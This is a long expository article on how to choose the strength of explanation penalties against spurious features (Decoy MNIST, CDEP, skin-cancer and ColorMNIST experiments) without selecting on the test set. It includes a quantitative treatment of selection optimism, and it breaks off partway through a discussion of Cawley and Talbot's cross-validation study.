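# Choosing the strength of an explanation penalty without leaking the test set

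## What an explanation penalty is and why its strength must be chosen

An explanation penalty is a term added to a machine-learning model's loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. The term grows when the model's explanation gives importance to input features that a person has marked as irrelevant. The explanation here is a set of scores, one for each input feature, that measure how strongly the feature affects the output. The penalty is meant to keep the model from relying on a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) lists hospital tags in chest x-rays and bandages in photographs of skin lesions among the spurious features that diagnostic models have relied on.

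Training with such a penalty requires choosing its strength, λ, which is its weight relative to the ordinary prediction loss. Choosing the λ with the best test accuracy makes the reported gain unreliable, because the test set is then used both to choose λ and to measure the gain. Choosing λ on ordinary held-out data avoids this problem but tends to give a λ at or near zero, because the spurious feature predicts the label in those data too.

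### Decoy MNIST

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced a widely used form of the penalty and a dataset for testing it, Decoy MNIST. The dataset is a modified version of MNIST, a collection of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. Each image has a 4×4 grey swatch added in a randomly chosen corner. In the training images, the shade of the swatch is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so a 0 has a shade of 255 and a 9 has a shade of 30. In the test images, the shade is random.

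On plain MNIST, a small network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% at test. On Decoy MNIST, the same network reached 99.6% in training but only 55% at test. The swatch made the training task slightly easier, but test accuracy was 41 points lower than on plain MNIST because the swatch's shade no longer matched the digit. Applying the penalty to the swatch pixels brought test accuracy back to about the plain MNIST level.

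A network that reads the digit and a network that reads the swatch both fit the training images, so the labels provide no basis for preferring the first. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, describes this as a limit of learning by example, because inputs and outputs alone leave many problems ambiguous. The annotations supply the information needed to prefer the network that reads the digit.

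Scores from different papers are hard to compare because authors have changed the dataset. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) uses a version with a swatch in each corner, where accuracy fell from 98.7% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues report 63.9% for their unpenalised network, averaged over groups of test images, and 92.2% with the 2017 penalty.

### The loss, term by term

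The loss of Ross and colleagues has three parts:

$$L = \sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

Here n runs over the training examples, k over the classes, d over the input features (for MNIST, the pixels) and i over the model's parameters θ.

The first part is the cross-entropy, the usual prediction loss for classifiers. The label y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so each example contributes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class.

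The second part is the explanation penalty, and λ₁ is the penalty strength, written λ elsewhere in this text. The derivative inside the brackets is the input gradient, which is how fast the sum of the log probabilities over all classes changes when one pixel becomes slightly brighter. The annotation matrix A is 1 where a person has marked a feature as irrelevant for an example and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying by A removes the gradients of unmarked pixels, and the loss squares the remaining gradients and adds them up.

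The third part is weight decay, a standard term that keeps the parameters small. Ross and colleagues set λ₂ to 0.0001. When Ghitu and colleagues reduced the share of annotated training images but kept weight decay unchanged, worst-group accuracy (defined below) hardly changed for any method that used weight decay. They hypothesise that weight decay either accounts for most of the effect of many earlier methods or is at least indispensable to them. A search over λ with λ₂ held fixed may therefore produce a different result from a search over both.

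Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features rather than enlarge those of relevant ones, because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when the input is far from the boundary between two classes. Nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be, either. They preferred a penalty to deleting the marked features because human annotations can be imprecise. Some examples can go without annotations, since a row of zeros in A adds nothing to the loss.

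### A small example

Suppose a logistic regression separates two classes using two input features, a pen stroke and the shade of a swatch. The annotation marks the swatch, so A is 1 for the swatch and 0 for the stroke. The model's weight on the swatch is 2, where a positive weight favours the correct class, and it gives that class a probability p of 0.9. In this two-class model, the derivative of the summed log probabilities with respect to a feature is the feature's weight times (1 − 2p). For the swatch that is 2 × (1 − 1.8) = −1.6, and its square is 2.56. The 0 in A removes the stroke's gradient from the penalty. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.9, or 0.105, so the loss for this input, leaving out weight decay, is 0.105 + 2.56λ.

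The table compares this model with two others on the same input. One relies on the stroke, is a little less confident, and has a small leftover weight of 0.05 on the swatch. The other ignores the input and gives each class a probability of one half.

| Model | Probability of correct class | Cross-entropy | Penalty before weighting | Loss at λ = 0 | Loss at λ = 1 | Loss at λ = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
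| Relies on the swatch | 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.56 | 0.105 | 2.665 | 2560.1 |
| Relies on the stroke | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.0009 | 0.223 | 0.224 | 1.123 |
| Guesses | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The swatch model has the lowest loss at λ = 0, the stroke model at λ = 1, and the guessing model at λ = 1000. The model with the lowest loss changes from swatch to stroke at a λ of about 0.046, and from stroke to guessing at about 522. These numbers are invented, and the useful range of λ depends on the model and on how the inputs are scaled. Although λ = 1000 ruins the model in the table, Ross and colleagues used that value for most of their experiments because it gave their two loss terms similar magnitudes.

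### What the strength does in practice

At λ = 0 the annotations have no effect, and the result is the 55% network. Ross and colleagues report that if λ is too large, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the model performs no better than random guessing, which is about 10% accuracy for ten digits. A model that gives the same output for every image has input gradients of zero, so its penalty is also zero.

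The change between the extremes can be gradual. Ross and colleagues also built a set of 5×5 colour images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the four corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row. Without a penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. As they raised the penalty strength λ on the corner pixels and annotated more images, the network moved to the top-row rule, but over a wide range of settings it used a mixture of both.

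*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) reports accuracy on its version of Decoy MNIST at several penalty strengths. The method in the table below combines a gradient penalty with training that makes the output insensitive to changes in the irrelevant pixels, and only λ varies between rows.

| λ | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.6 | 51.4 |
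| 0.0001 | 75.5 | 57.2 |
| 0.1 | 96.8 | 94.2 |
| 1 | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| 1.5 | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| 5 | 91.6 | 87.6 |

The paper describes its results as broadly stable, which is fair for penalty strengths between 0.1 and 1.5. But the average drops by five points at 5 and by more than twenty at 0.0001. Someone who started the search at the wrong order of magnitude could easily conclude that the method does little.

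A good value for one method also does not carry over to another. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) compares several penalties on Decoy MNIST over strengths from 0.01 to 1,000,000, and the values chosen for that dataset range from 1 to 1,000,000. Some methods, including contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), which does not use the input gradient to measure importance, produced a very small penalty at λ = 1 and needed a large multiplier. Large multipliers made training unstable, so the experimenters had to calibrate λ carefully and cap the penalty to keep the models from collapsing into random guessing.

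### Training, validation and test data

Machine-learning developers normally divide the available examples into three sets. They fit the model's parameters on the training set. They keep the validation set out of the fitting and use it to make decisions about training, such as the value of λ. They measure the finished model on the test set. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) compares the validation set to a mock exam and the test set to the final exam, which the developer should use only once, after making all the decisions.

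A single validation set leaves fewer examples for training, a problem that cross-validation reduces. In k-fold cross-validation, the developer splits the training data into k parts, trains k models with a different part left out each time, scores each model on the part it didn't see, and averages the k scores. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) notes that practitioners use the procedure more often to choose between models than to measure one. The procedure uses only the training data, so the test set stays untouched.

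Once a score has been used to choose a setting, it is no longer an independent measurement of that setting. Accuracy on a finite set of examples is partly luck, because a model may do slightly better or worse on them than it would on new ones. When a developer tries several values of λ and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is likely to include good luck that will not repeat on new data. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) therefore rules out the validation score as the final estimate and requires separate data for it. Using a test set repeatedly causes the same problem. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) points out that people rarely use held-out data only once, and that testing many predictors on the same data and reporting only the best is a well-known source of trouble.

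When the data contain a spurious feature, the training, validation and test sets may not come from the same source, although textbook accounts usually assume they do. We therefore need to distinguish two kinds of validation set. An in-distribution validation set consists of held-out examples drawn like the training data, with the same spurious correlation. In the 2021 paper on Bayesian networks, this set was 6,000 of the 60,000 Decoy MNIST training images, in which the shade still indicates the digit. A shifted validation set consists of held-out examples, separate from the test set, in which the correlation is absent, weakened or reversed. Decoy MNIST images with random shades would work if none were also in the test set. Even when an in-distribution set is independent of the training examples, it can measure the wrong thing, because a network can score higher on it by using the swatch.

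### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Many datasets contain a few examples that break the spurious correlation, and average accuracy hides how a model does on them. Researchers therefore divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) illustrates this with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The label is blond or not blond and the spurious feature is the person's gender, so there are four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

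Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, show how much the two measures can differ. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water and land, so that 95% of the birds of each kind in the training set had the matching background. A network with standard training reached an average test accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training images. In data with those proportions, a model could misclassify all of these birds and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy.

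For the validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues placed half the birds of each kind on each background, so that the rare groups had enough images for a usable estimate. They could do this because they made the images themselves. They warn that a randomly split validation set would have been as skewed as the training set, which would probably have made tuning by worst-group accuracy harder and noisier.

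### Which data and which score

A selection rule is the stated criterion and data used to pick one value of λ from those tried. It must specify which score decides and which data that score is computed on. The data may be the test set, an in-distribution validation set, a shifted validation set, or folds of the training data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) states its rule as the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

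The choice of score can change the answer even when the data stay the same. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* also lists results for the gradient penalty alone, at three strengths:

| λ | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.2 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 64.1 | 28.1 |
| 20 | 49.1 | 33.2 |

Average accuracy is highest at λ = 10 and worst-group accuracy is highest at λ = 20, although the spread of ±4.3 points around the 33.2 makes the advantage of λ = 20 somewhat uncertain.

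The data also limit which scores are useful. If the random test shades of Decoy MNIST come from the same ten values as the training shades, the ten digits and ten shades form 100 groups. An in-distribution validation set has examples only in the ten groups where the shade matches the digit, and a network that relied only on the swatch could score close to 100% in all ten.

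## How published studies chose the strength

A paper may give its selection rule in a single sentence, and whether its reported gain is a fair measurement can depend on how that sentence is worded. CDEP, for example, changed the sentence between versions, but the scores it describes stayed the same.

### How CDEP works

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, proposed CDEP as an alternative to penalising the input gradient. It relies on a technique called contextual decomposition. The user picks a group of input features, such as the pixels of a swatch, and the technique goes through the network layer by layer, separating that group's contribution, β, from everything else, γ. The two parts add up to the logits, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities.

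If a model computes a single score as 2 × swatch + 3 × stroke, a swatch of 1 and a stroke of 0.5 give a score of 3.5. This splits into β = 2 for the swatch and γ = 1.5 for the rest. Deeper networks need rules for splitting each layer, but the parts still add up to the output.

The explanation penalty measures how far β is from the importance the user wants:

$$\lambda\sum_i\sum_S \lVert \beta(x_{i,S})-\text{expl}_{x_{i,S}}\rVert_1$$

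Here i indexes the training examples and S indexes the marked groups of features. The target, expl, is zero for a feature the model should ignore. The double bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences.

A gradient penalty requires the training software to compute the gradient of a gradient. CDEP avoids this step by computing its importance scores during the network's ordinary forward pass. It was still slower on Decoy MNIST, where it took 17.1 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 11.2 for the input-gradient penalty, and it used more memory. CDEP had the advantage when the experimenters froze the early layers of a large network and trained only the last ones, as they did for skin cancer.

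### One sentence, two wordings

Rieger and colleagues compared CDEP with Ross and colleagues' input-gradient penalty and with expected gradients, which averages gradients over many points between an input and reference examples. The table gives test accuracy in per cent on two altered versions of MNIST, averaged over thirty runs.

| Dataset | No penalty | CDEP | Input-gradient penalty | Expected gradients |
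|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 60.1 ± 5.1 | 97.2 ± 0.8 | 99.0 ± 1.0 | 97.8 ± 0.2 |
| ColorMNIST | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 31.0 ± 2.3 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 10.0 ± 0.1 |

Versions 1 and 2 of the paper, both from 2019, say that the best λ was "chosen via cross-validation on the test accuracy", while versions 3 and 4, from 2020, say that the cross-validation was "on the validation set". The four Decoy MNIST scores are the same in every version.

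If the 2019 wording is literally true, the authors trained a network at each λ, measured each one on the test images, and reported the best score, which is test-set selection. The 2020 wording would then be wrong unless they had repeated the search.

It may also have been loose wording. In cross-validation, many people call the part left out of training the "test fold", so "test accuracy" could mean accuracy on held-out training data. The 2020 wording would then be a clarification and would not have required new scores.

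Or the authors may have repeated the search on a validation set after posting version 2. If the search chose the same values of λ, they could have kept the existing test scores or reproduced them with the same random seeds. Runs with new seeds would probably have given slightly different scores. If the ± figures are standard deviations over thirty runs, there is only about a 2% chance that new averages for all three penalties would match the old ones to one decimal place.

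The text of the four versions does not show which of these happened. The README of the paper's code repository, *deep explanation penalization*, describes no validation split. Evidence would have to come from the scripts that build the Decoy MNIST data and train on it, from saved results of the λ search, or from code changes between versions 2 and 3. If the code does contain a split, someone would also need to check whether the swatches in that split have random shades.

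Luck cannot explain most of CDEP's 37-point gain on Decoy MNIST. Repeated CDEP runs varied by about 0.8 points and MNIST has 10,000 test images, so selection optimism should be small by comparison. The ranking of the three penalties is less certain because their scores are within 1.8 points of each other.

More seriously, selecting λ on the test set would have used information that a user of the method may not have. Test images with uninformative swatches make it possible to see which values of λ stop the network from using the swatch, but a hospital whose x-rays all carry the same misleading tags has no such images. The 97.2% would then show that a good λ exists without showing that the hospital could find one.

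### What the ColorMNIST scores imply

The ColorMNIST experiment is another clue to the selection rule. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours at test. The network trained without a penalty got almost every test image wrong because it had learned the colours instead of the shapes.

The 10.0% for expected gradients is what a network scores by giving the same answer to every image. According to the paper's supplement, expected gradients reached this level only when the penalty was strong enough to make the network's prediction constant. With a weaker penalty, the network did worse on the test images because it still relied on the colours.

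The accuracy ranking of these networks would have been reversed on an in-distribution validation set. On images with the training colours, a network that relied on colour would be right nearly every time, while one that always predicted the same class would be right about 10% of the time. Selection by accuracy on such a set could not reasonably have picked the constant network, so whoever chose the reported setting almost certainly looked at images with altered colours, either in the test set or in a separate shifted validation set.

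This inference may not hold for Decoy MNIST. Although the table covers both datasets, the sentence about cross-validation that refers to it is in the paragraph on Decoy MNIST, so the selection rule may have differed between the two. The ColorMNIST result still makes it harder to read "the validation set" as an ordinary random split of the training data throughout.

The range of the search is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The search covered λ from 10⁻¹ to 10⁴ for all tasks. The range excludes zero, so even a validation set that favoured weak penalties could not have removed the penalty completely. But CDEP needed a large multiplier in the 2022 typology's experiments. If the same was true of the original code, a rule that selected values near 0.1 would probably not have produced 97.2%.

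The paper does not give the number of values tried. One value for each power of ten would make six, and two per power of ten would make eleven. The count matters because selection optimism tends to grow with the number of noisy scores compared. It also matters to anyone repeating the work, who cannot tell from the range alone whether the authors tried the strength that worked best.

### Small margins on skin cancer

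CDEP's gain was much smaller when the task was to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs. Rieger and colleagues used 21,654 images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, of which 2,282 showed malignant lesions. About half the benign images contained a colourful patch, and none of the malignant ones did. A network could therefore classify any lesion with a patch as benign.

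A program found the patches by dividing each image into segments and picking out those whose colour differed substantially from typical Caucasian skin. The study then penalised any importance the network gave to these segments. It measured the results on the whole test set and on only the test images without patches, where the shortcut was unavailable.

The table below gives the results in version 4, averaged over three runs. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen malignant image a higher malignancy score than a randomly chosen benign one. F1 combines the share of malignant lesions found with the share of malignant predictions that were correct.

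| Training method | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| No penalty, patch images left out of training | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

On the images without patches, CDEP's AUC was 0.02 higher than that of the unpenalised network and 0.01 higher than that of the network trained without patch images. Results varied little between runs, with standard deviations below 0.006. But the AUCs are rounded, so a margin of 0.01 could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.02. Three runs also give little information about how the result would change with different test images. How λ was chosen matters more with margins this narrow than with a gain of 37 points, and the paper gives no separate selection rule for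 this experiment.

CDEP also did slightly better on the full test set, which includes the images with patches. Tuning on ordinary validation data would therefore not necessarily have led to a penalty of zero here. A patch identifies only some of the benign images, so a network still needs to learn about lesions to classify the rest, whereas in Decoy MNIST the swatch reveals the label of every training image.

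The skin-cancer table changed between versions 3 and 4. Version 3 gave F1 scores of 0.67 without the penalty and 0.73 with CDEP, as did the slides for the conference talk, also called *Interpretations are useful*. In version 4, the corresponding scores on images without patches are 0.56 and 0.61. The gain from CDEP is about the same, but both scores fell by roughly twice that gain. A new choice of λ cannot explain the drop, because the score without the penalty doesn't depend on λ and it fell too. Something else must have changed, such as the data, the split, the training or the calculation of the score, but version 4 contains no explanation.

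The ColorMNIST numbers also differ between sources. The repository's README gives an improvement from 0.5% to 25.1%, whereas version 4 gives 0.2% to 31.0%. Here too the unpenalised score differs, so λ cannot be the only cause. Anyone reproducing the work first has to decide which numbers to aim for.

### An unequal search for the rival method

In the skin-cancer table, the network trained with the input-gradient penalty scores 0.75, well below the 0.87 of the network with no penalty. Rieger and colleagues concluded that penalising gradients does not help with complex features like the patches and even makes it harder for the network to learn relevant ones.

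A footnote to the experiment weakens that conclusion. The input-gradient penalty needed so much memory that the researchers had to limit the batch size, the number of images processed per update, to 16. They also used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a thousandth of the standard rate for their skin-cancer networks (0.01), because training broke down at higher rates. They add that these limits ruled out a wider sweep of the penalty's hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training.

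The size of the shortfall, 0.12, is a reason for doubt. As λ approaches zero, the input-gradient method becomes ordinary training, so a search that included a small enough λ should have found a network about as good as the unpenalised one, provided both used the same batch size and learning rate. The drop suggests that the penalty was too strong, the restricted training settings were poor, or both.

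Training a network without a penalty at a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ could have separated these explanations. If that network had also scored about 0.75, the settings would have been to blame. A score near 0.87 would have pointed to the penalty, and a wider search over λ could then have shown whether a weaker one worked. Without this comparison, the table shows only that the method performed badly under the settings that were feasible, not that penalising gradients fails on skin images.

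The memory limit is still a practical drawback for anyone with the same hardware. But on Decoy MNIST, where memory was not a problem, the input-gradient penalty had the highest score of the three.

### Rules for the other experiments

Version 4 describes five main experiments. The stated search range applies to all five, but the paper explicitly links a selection rule to only one.

| Experiment | Spurious feature in the test data | Selection rule for λ in version 4 |
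|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | Grey swatch; how it differs from training is not described | Cross-validation on the validation set |
| ColorMNIST | Colours inverted | No separate rule |
| Skin cancer | Patches present, with a second score on images without them | No separate rule |
| COMPAS | None added by the authors | No separate rule; 10% of the data set aside for validation |
| Movie reviews | Inserted or altered words no longer indicate the label | No separate rule |

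COMPAS is a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The experiment aimed to lower the rate at which the model wrongly labelled people as future offenders, especially Black defendants, while keeping accuracy steady. CDEP reduced that rate for Black defendants from 0.47 to 0.39, and accuracy rose from 67.8% to 68.8%. The paper gives the proportions of the data split, but a reader also needs to know which goal was used to choose λ, because the setting that minimises wrongful labels may not give the highest accuracy.

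The movie-review experiment used planted words that indicated whether a review was positive or negative. In one version, these words were "he" and "she", which appeared in only about 2% of the training sentences. Accuracy was measured only on the test sentences that contained them, and CDEP raised it from 64.2% to 78.0%. If the words are as rare in the test set, that score is based on few sentences and is more affected by chance than a score on the full set. Knowing how the penalty strength was chosen and how many sentences were scored would help a reader judge how much of the 14-point gain to trust.

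An independent reproduction could check both the scores and how λ was chosen. *Re-CDEP* reimplements the method in a different software library, TensorFlow, and grew out of a submission to the spring 2021 ML Reproducibility Challenge. It includes code for the skin-cancer, movie-review and Decoy MNIST experiments. Its README explains how to run them but gives no scores, so the README alone does not confirm or contradict the published results.

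### Test-set selection on a shared benchmark

The problem of choosing settings on shifted test data also arises outside work on explanation penalties. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) examined how researchers had used VQA-CP, a benchmark in which a model answers questions about images. Its designers divided the data so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. A model that has only memorised the usual answers should therefore do badly.

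Teney and colleagues found that researchers were using the test set for model selection. They also found that most published methods relied on knowing how the benchmark's designers had built the split, and that researchers retrained their models on another dataset with more balanced answers to report performance on ordinary data. The two scores they published therefore came from differently trained models.

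These faults can reinforce each other. Suppose that "yes" is the right answer to 90% of the yes-or-no questions in training but only 10% of those in the test set. A model that always answers "no" would score 90% on the test set without looking at the images. A developer who chose the penalty strength by that score would favor a setting that switched the model's usual answer from "yes" to "no", even if the model had learned nothing about images. These numbers are invented, but Teney and colleagues showed that very simple methods, one of which generated answers at random, beat the best published results on some types of question.

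ColorMNIST has a milder version of the same problem. A network that ignores its input scores 10% on the test set, while one that follows the inverted colours scores 0.2%. A rise from 0.2% to 10% is therefore no evidence that the network has begun to use shape. CDEP's 31.0% is well above 10%, which suggests some use of shape.

### Rules that name different data

The table below compares the stated rules of several works discussed so far. It covers only selected papers, so it cannot show how common each rule is. The last two works do not use explanation penalties, but they address the same reliance on spurious features and involve choosing comparable settings.

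| Work | What decided the setting | Data used for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, 2017, most experiments | Similar size of the two loss terms | Training data |
| Rieger and colleagues, versions 1 and 2, 2019 | "Test accuracy" | Test set or held-out folds, depending on the reading |
| Rieger and colleagues, versions 3 and 4, 2020 | Cross-validation | Validation set; the wording leaves open whether it is shifted |
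| Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | Worst-group accuracy | Shifted validation set |
| *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, 2025 | Highest worst-group accuracy | Validation data |

Ross and colleagues' rule, which matches the size of two loss terms, needs no examples that break the spurious correlation, but it does not measure whether the network has stopped using the swatch. Sagawa and colleagues' rule directly measures failure caused by the spurious correlation, but it needs enough validation images of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Readers cannot tell from the phrase "a validation set" whether a study had such examples. For Decoy MNIST, it would have been enough to state whether the validation swatches had random shades.

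## How much choosing on the test set inflates the result

A developer who picks the penalty strength λ by test accuracy and then reports that accuracy makes the method look better than it is. The winning score is partly luck, and the developer chose λ using a kind of test image that a user may not have. Selection optimism is the expected amount of luck in the winning score.

Testing on new images from the same source would reveal the inflation due to luck, but not the inflation due to choosing λ with access to such images. In the first Decoy MNIST table from *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, average accuracy was 75.5% at λ = 0.0001 and 96.9% at λ = 1. If a developer without any random-shade images would have chosen 0.0001, choosing on the test set adds 21.4 points to the reported accuracy. Nearly all of that gain would remain on ten thousand new digits with random shades,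 because the network trained at λ = 1 handles random shades better.

### The best of several noisy scores

Suppose two values of λ both give a true accuracy of 90%, and each test score is independently equally likely to be 89% or 91%. The higher score is 91% in three of the four possible cases and 89% in the other, so it averages 90.5%. A developer who picks the λ with the higher test score and reports that score would overstate its accuracy by half a point on average.

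The same thing happens with any number of settings. Let μⱼ be the true accuracy of setting j on the test distribution, and let Xⱼ be its measured score, which equals μⱼ on average. In every experiment the highest score is at least as large as Xⱼ, whichever j one looks at. Its average is therefore at least as large as every μⱼ:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j X_j\big]\;\ge\;\max_j \mathbb{E}[X_j]\;=\;\max_j \mu_j$$

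The setting the developer picks cannot have a true accuracy above the largest μⱼ. The winning score is therefore, on average, at least as high as the winning setting's true accuracy, and it is strictly higher whenever luck can change which setting wins.

The size of the excess depends on the number of settings, k, and on the standard deviation of the error in each score, σ. If all the settings are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the excess is σ times a number that depends only on k:

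| Settings compared (k) | Selection optimism |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 6 | 1.27σ |
| 11 | 1.59σ |
| 20 | 1.87σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |

The optimism grows slowly with k. Going from 20 settings to 100 increases the optimism by only about a third, whereas halving σ cuts it in half. The rows for 6 and 11 settings correspond to the two likely sizes of the CDEP search.

Real searches usually produce less optimism than the table shows, because all the settings are scored on the same test images. An unusually hard set of images lowers every score, and an error that all the settings share doesn't change which one scores highest. If the errors of any two scores have correlation ρ, the optimism is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For example, if two networks are each right on 97% of the images, and exactly one of them is right on 2% of the images, their scores have a correlation of about 0.66, which cuts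 the optimism by about 40%. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives such similarity between models as a reason researchers can reuse a test set more often than theory suggests.

The optimism is also smaller when one setting is clearly better than the others. With two equally accurate settings, it is 0.56σ. If one is truly better by 2σ, the optimism falls to 0.21σ, and at a difference of 4σ it is only 0.01σ, because the better setting is chosen almost every time, whether or not its score was lucky. For the same reason, values of λ that perform far worse than the best add almost nothing. If only three of twenty strengths perform well, the optimism is closer to that of a search over three settings than over twenty.

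### The optimism in accuracy points

Two sources of error contribute to σ. The first is the limited number of test images. For a network with true accuracy p, measured on n independent images, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

σ is 0.17 points at 97% accuracy on 10,000 images, the size of the MNIST test set, and 1.4 points at 85% accuracy on a group of 642 images.

Training is the other source of variation, because networks trained at the same λ start from random weights and see the training images in random order. CDEP's accuracy on ColorMNIST was 31.0 ± 2.3, so 2.3 points is a realistic standard deviation for a single run. Averaging thirty runs divides it by √30, to 0.42 points.

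The table below gives the optimism for a search over twenty equally good settings with independent errors, and compares it with reported gains of 37 and 2 points.

| Source of error | σ (points) | Optimism (points) | Share of a 37-point gain | Share of a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 test images, 97% accuracy | 0.17 | 0.3 | 1% | 16% |
| 642 test images, 85% accuracy | 1.4 | 2.6 | 7% | 132% |
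| Training, one run per setting | 2.3 | 4.3 | 12% | 215% |
| Training, average of thirty runs | 0.42 | 0.8 | 2% | 39% |

Subtracting the largest optimism in the four cases from a 37-point gain still leaves more than 32 points. A 2-point gain could be entirely luck in the two middle rows. For CDEP's own result on Decoy MNIST, combining the error from 10,000 images with the run-to-run deviation of 0.8 points gives an optimism of about 0.4 points for twenty settings, and less for six or eleven. This is negligible compared with the 37-point gain, but not compared with the 0.6-point difference between CDEP and expected gradients.

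The skin-cancer margins are even narrower. Rieger and colleagues give 0.006 as the upper limit on how much the AUC of a single run varies. At that limit, the average of three runs would vary by about 0.0035, and the best of twenty equally good settings would score about 0.006 above its true AUC. CDEP's lead over the network trained without patch images was 0.01. The limited number of test images would add further error.

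Luck in training, unlike luck in the test images, can carry over to new images, because a network that scored well thanks to a fortunate random start may really be better than most networks trained at the same λ. That benefits someone who downloads the network, but not someone who trains a new one at the published λ. A recommendation of a method is a claim about new networks, so the developer has to retrain at the chosen λ with fresh random seeds to remove this part of the optimism.

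### A tuned method against an untuned baseline

A gain is the difference between two scores, so it also depends on how many versions of the baseline the developer tries. Suppose a penalty has no effect at any strength, and a developer tries twenty strengths but trains the baseline only once. On the group of 642 images, the best penalised network will appear to be 2.6 points better than the baseline on average. If the developer also tries five versions of the baseline, such as five amounts of weight decay, the baseline's best score is inflated by about 1.6 points and the apparent gain falls to 1.0. With twenty versions of each, the inflation cancels on average.

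Including λ = 0 in the search does not remove the inflation if the developer uses the score at zero as the baseline. The best score can never be lower than that baseline, so the penalty can never appear to do harm. If twenty settings, including zero, are equally good, some positive λ beats the unpenalised network 95% of the time.

Unequal tuning also favors the penalized model when some settings are truly better than others. A search over twenty settings finds a good one, while a baseline trained once at default values may be far from its best. The resulting gain isn't due to luck, so it would also appear on new test data, and a reader would wrongly credit it to the penalty.

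### Two measurements of the bias

The calculations so far assume normal errors and equal settings. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the bias by simulation. Their subject was gene-expression data, where researchers may have thousands of measurements from a few dozen patients. For each simulation they generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples, 20 in each of two classes, and 6,000 random features with the same distribution in both classes. No classifier can do better than 50% error on such data except by luck.

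On each dataset, Varma and Simon tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation and recorded the lowest cross-validation error. They then trained a classifier on all 40 samples, using the settings that gave that error, and tested it on 20,000 new samples. The first kind, shrunken centroids, assigns a sample to the class with the nearest average profile. It had one setting, which controlled how many genes it used. The second, a support vector machine, had two settings.

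| Classifier | Lowest cross-validation error, mean | Error on new samples, mean | Datasets where the estimate was over 20 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 37.8% | 50.0% | 22.2% |
| Support vector machine | 41.7% | 50.0% | 25.3% |

These figures fit the simple theory fairly well. With 40 samples and a 50% error rate, σ is 7.9 points. The 12.2-point bias for shrunken centroids is about 1.5σ, roughly the bias that ten independent, equally good settings would produce. The researchers tried values between 0.01 and 1, and neighbouring values probably gave similar classifiers.

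Varma and Simon add an argument that does not assume normal errors. If all k settings are equally good, and their error estimates are independent and each as likely to be too low as too high, the lowest estimate falls below the true error with probability 1 − (1/2)ᵏ, which is about 98% for six settings. They also point out that the original paper on shrunken centroids chose the amount of shrinkage using both the cross-validation error and the test error, which made the test set part of the training process.

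Forty samples is very few. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, used thirteen standard datasets with 140 to 1,300 training examples each. They tuned the two settings of a kernel ridge regression classifier and estimated its error by ten-fold cross-validation in two ways. In the external version, they tuned once on all the data, then cross-validated with the settings fixed. In the internal version, they tuned separately within each fold, without the examples held out for scoring.

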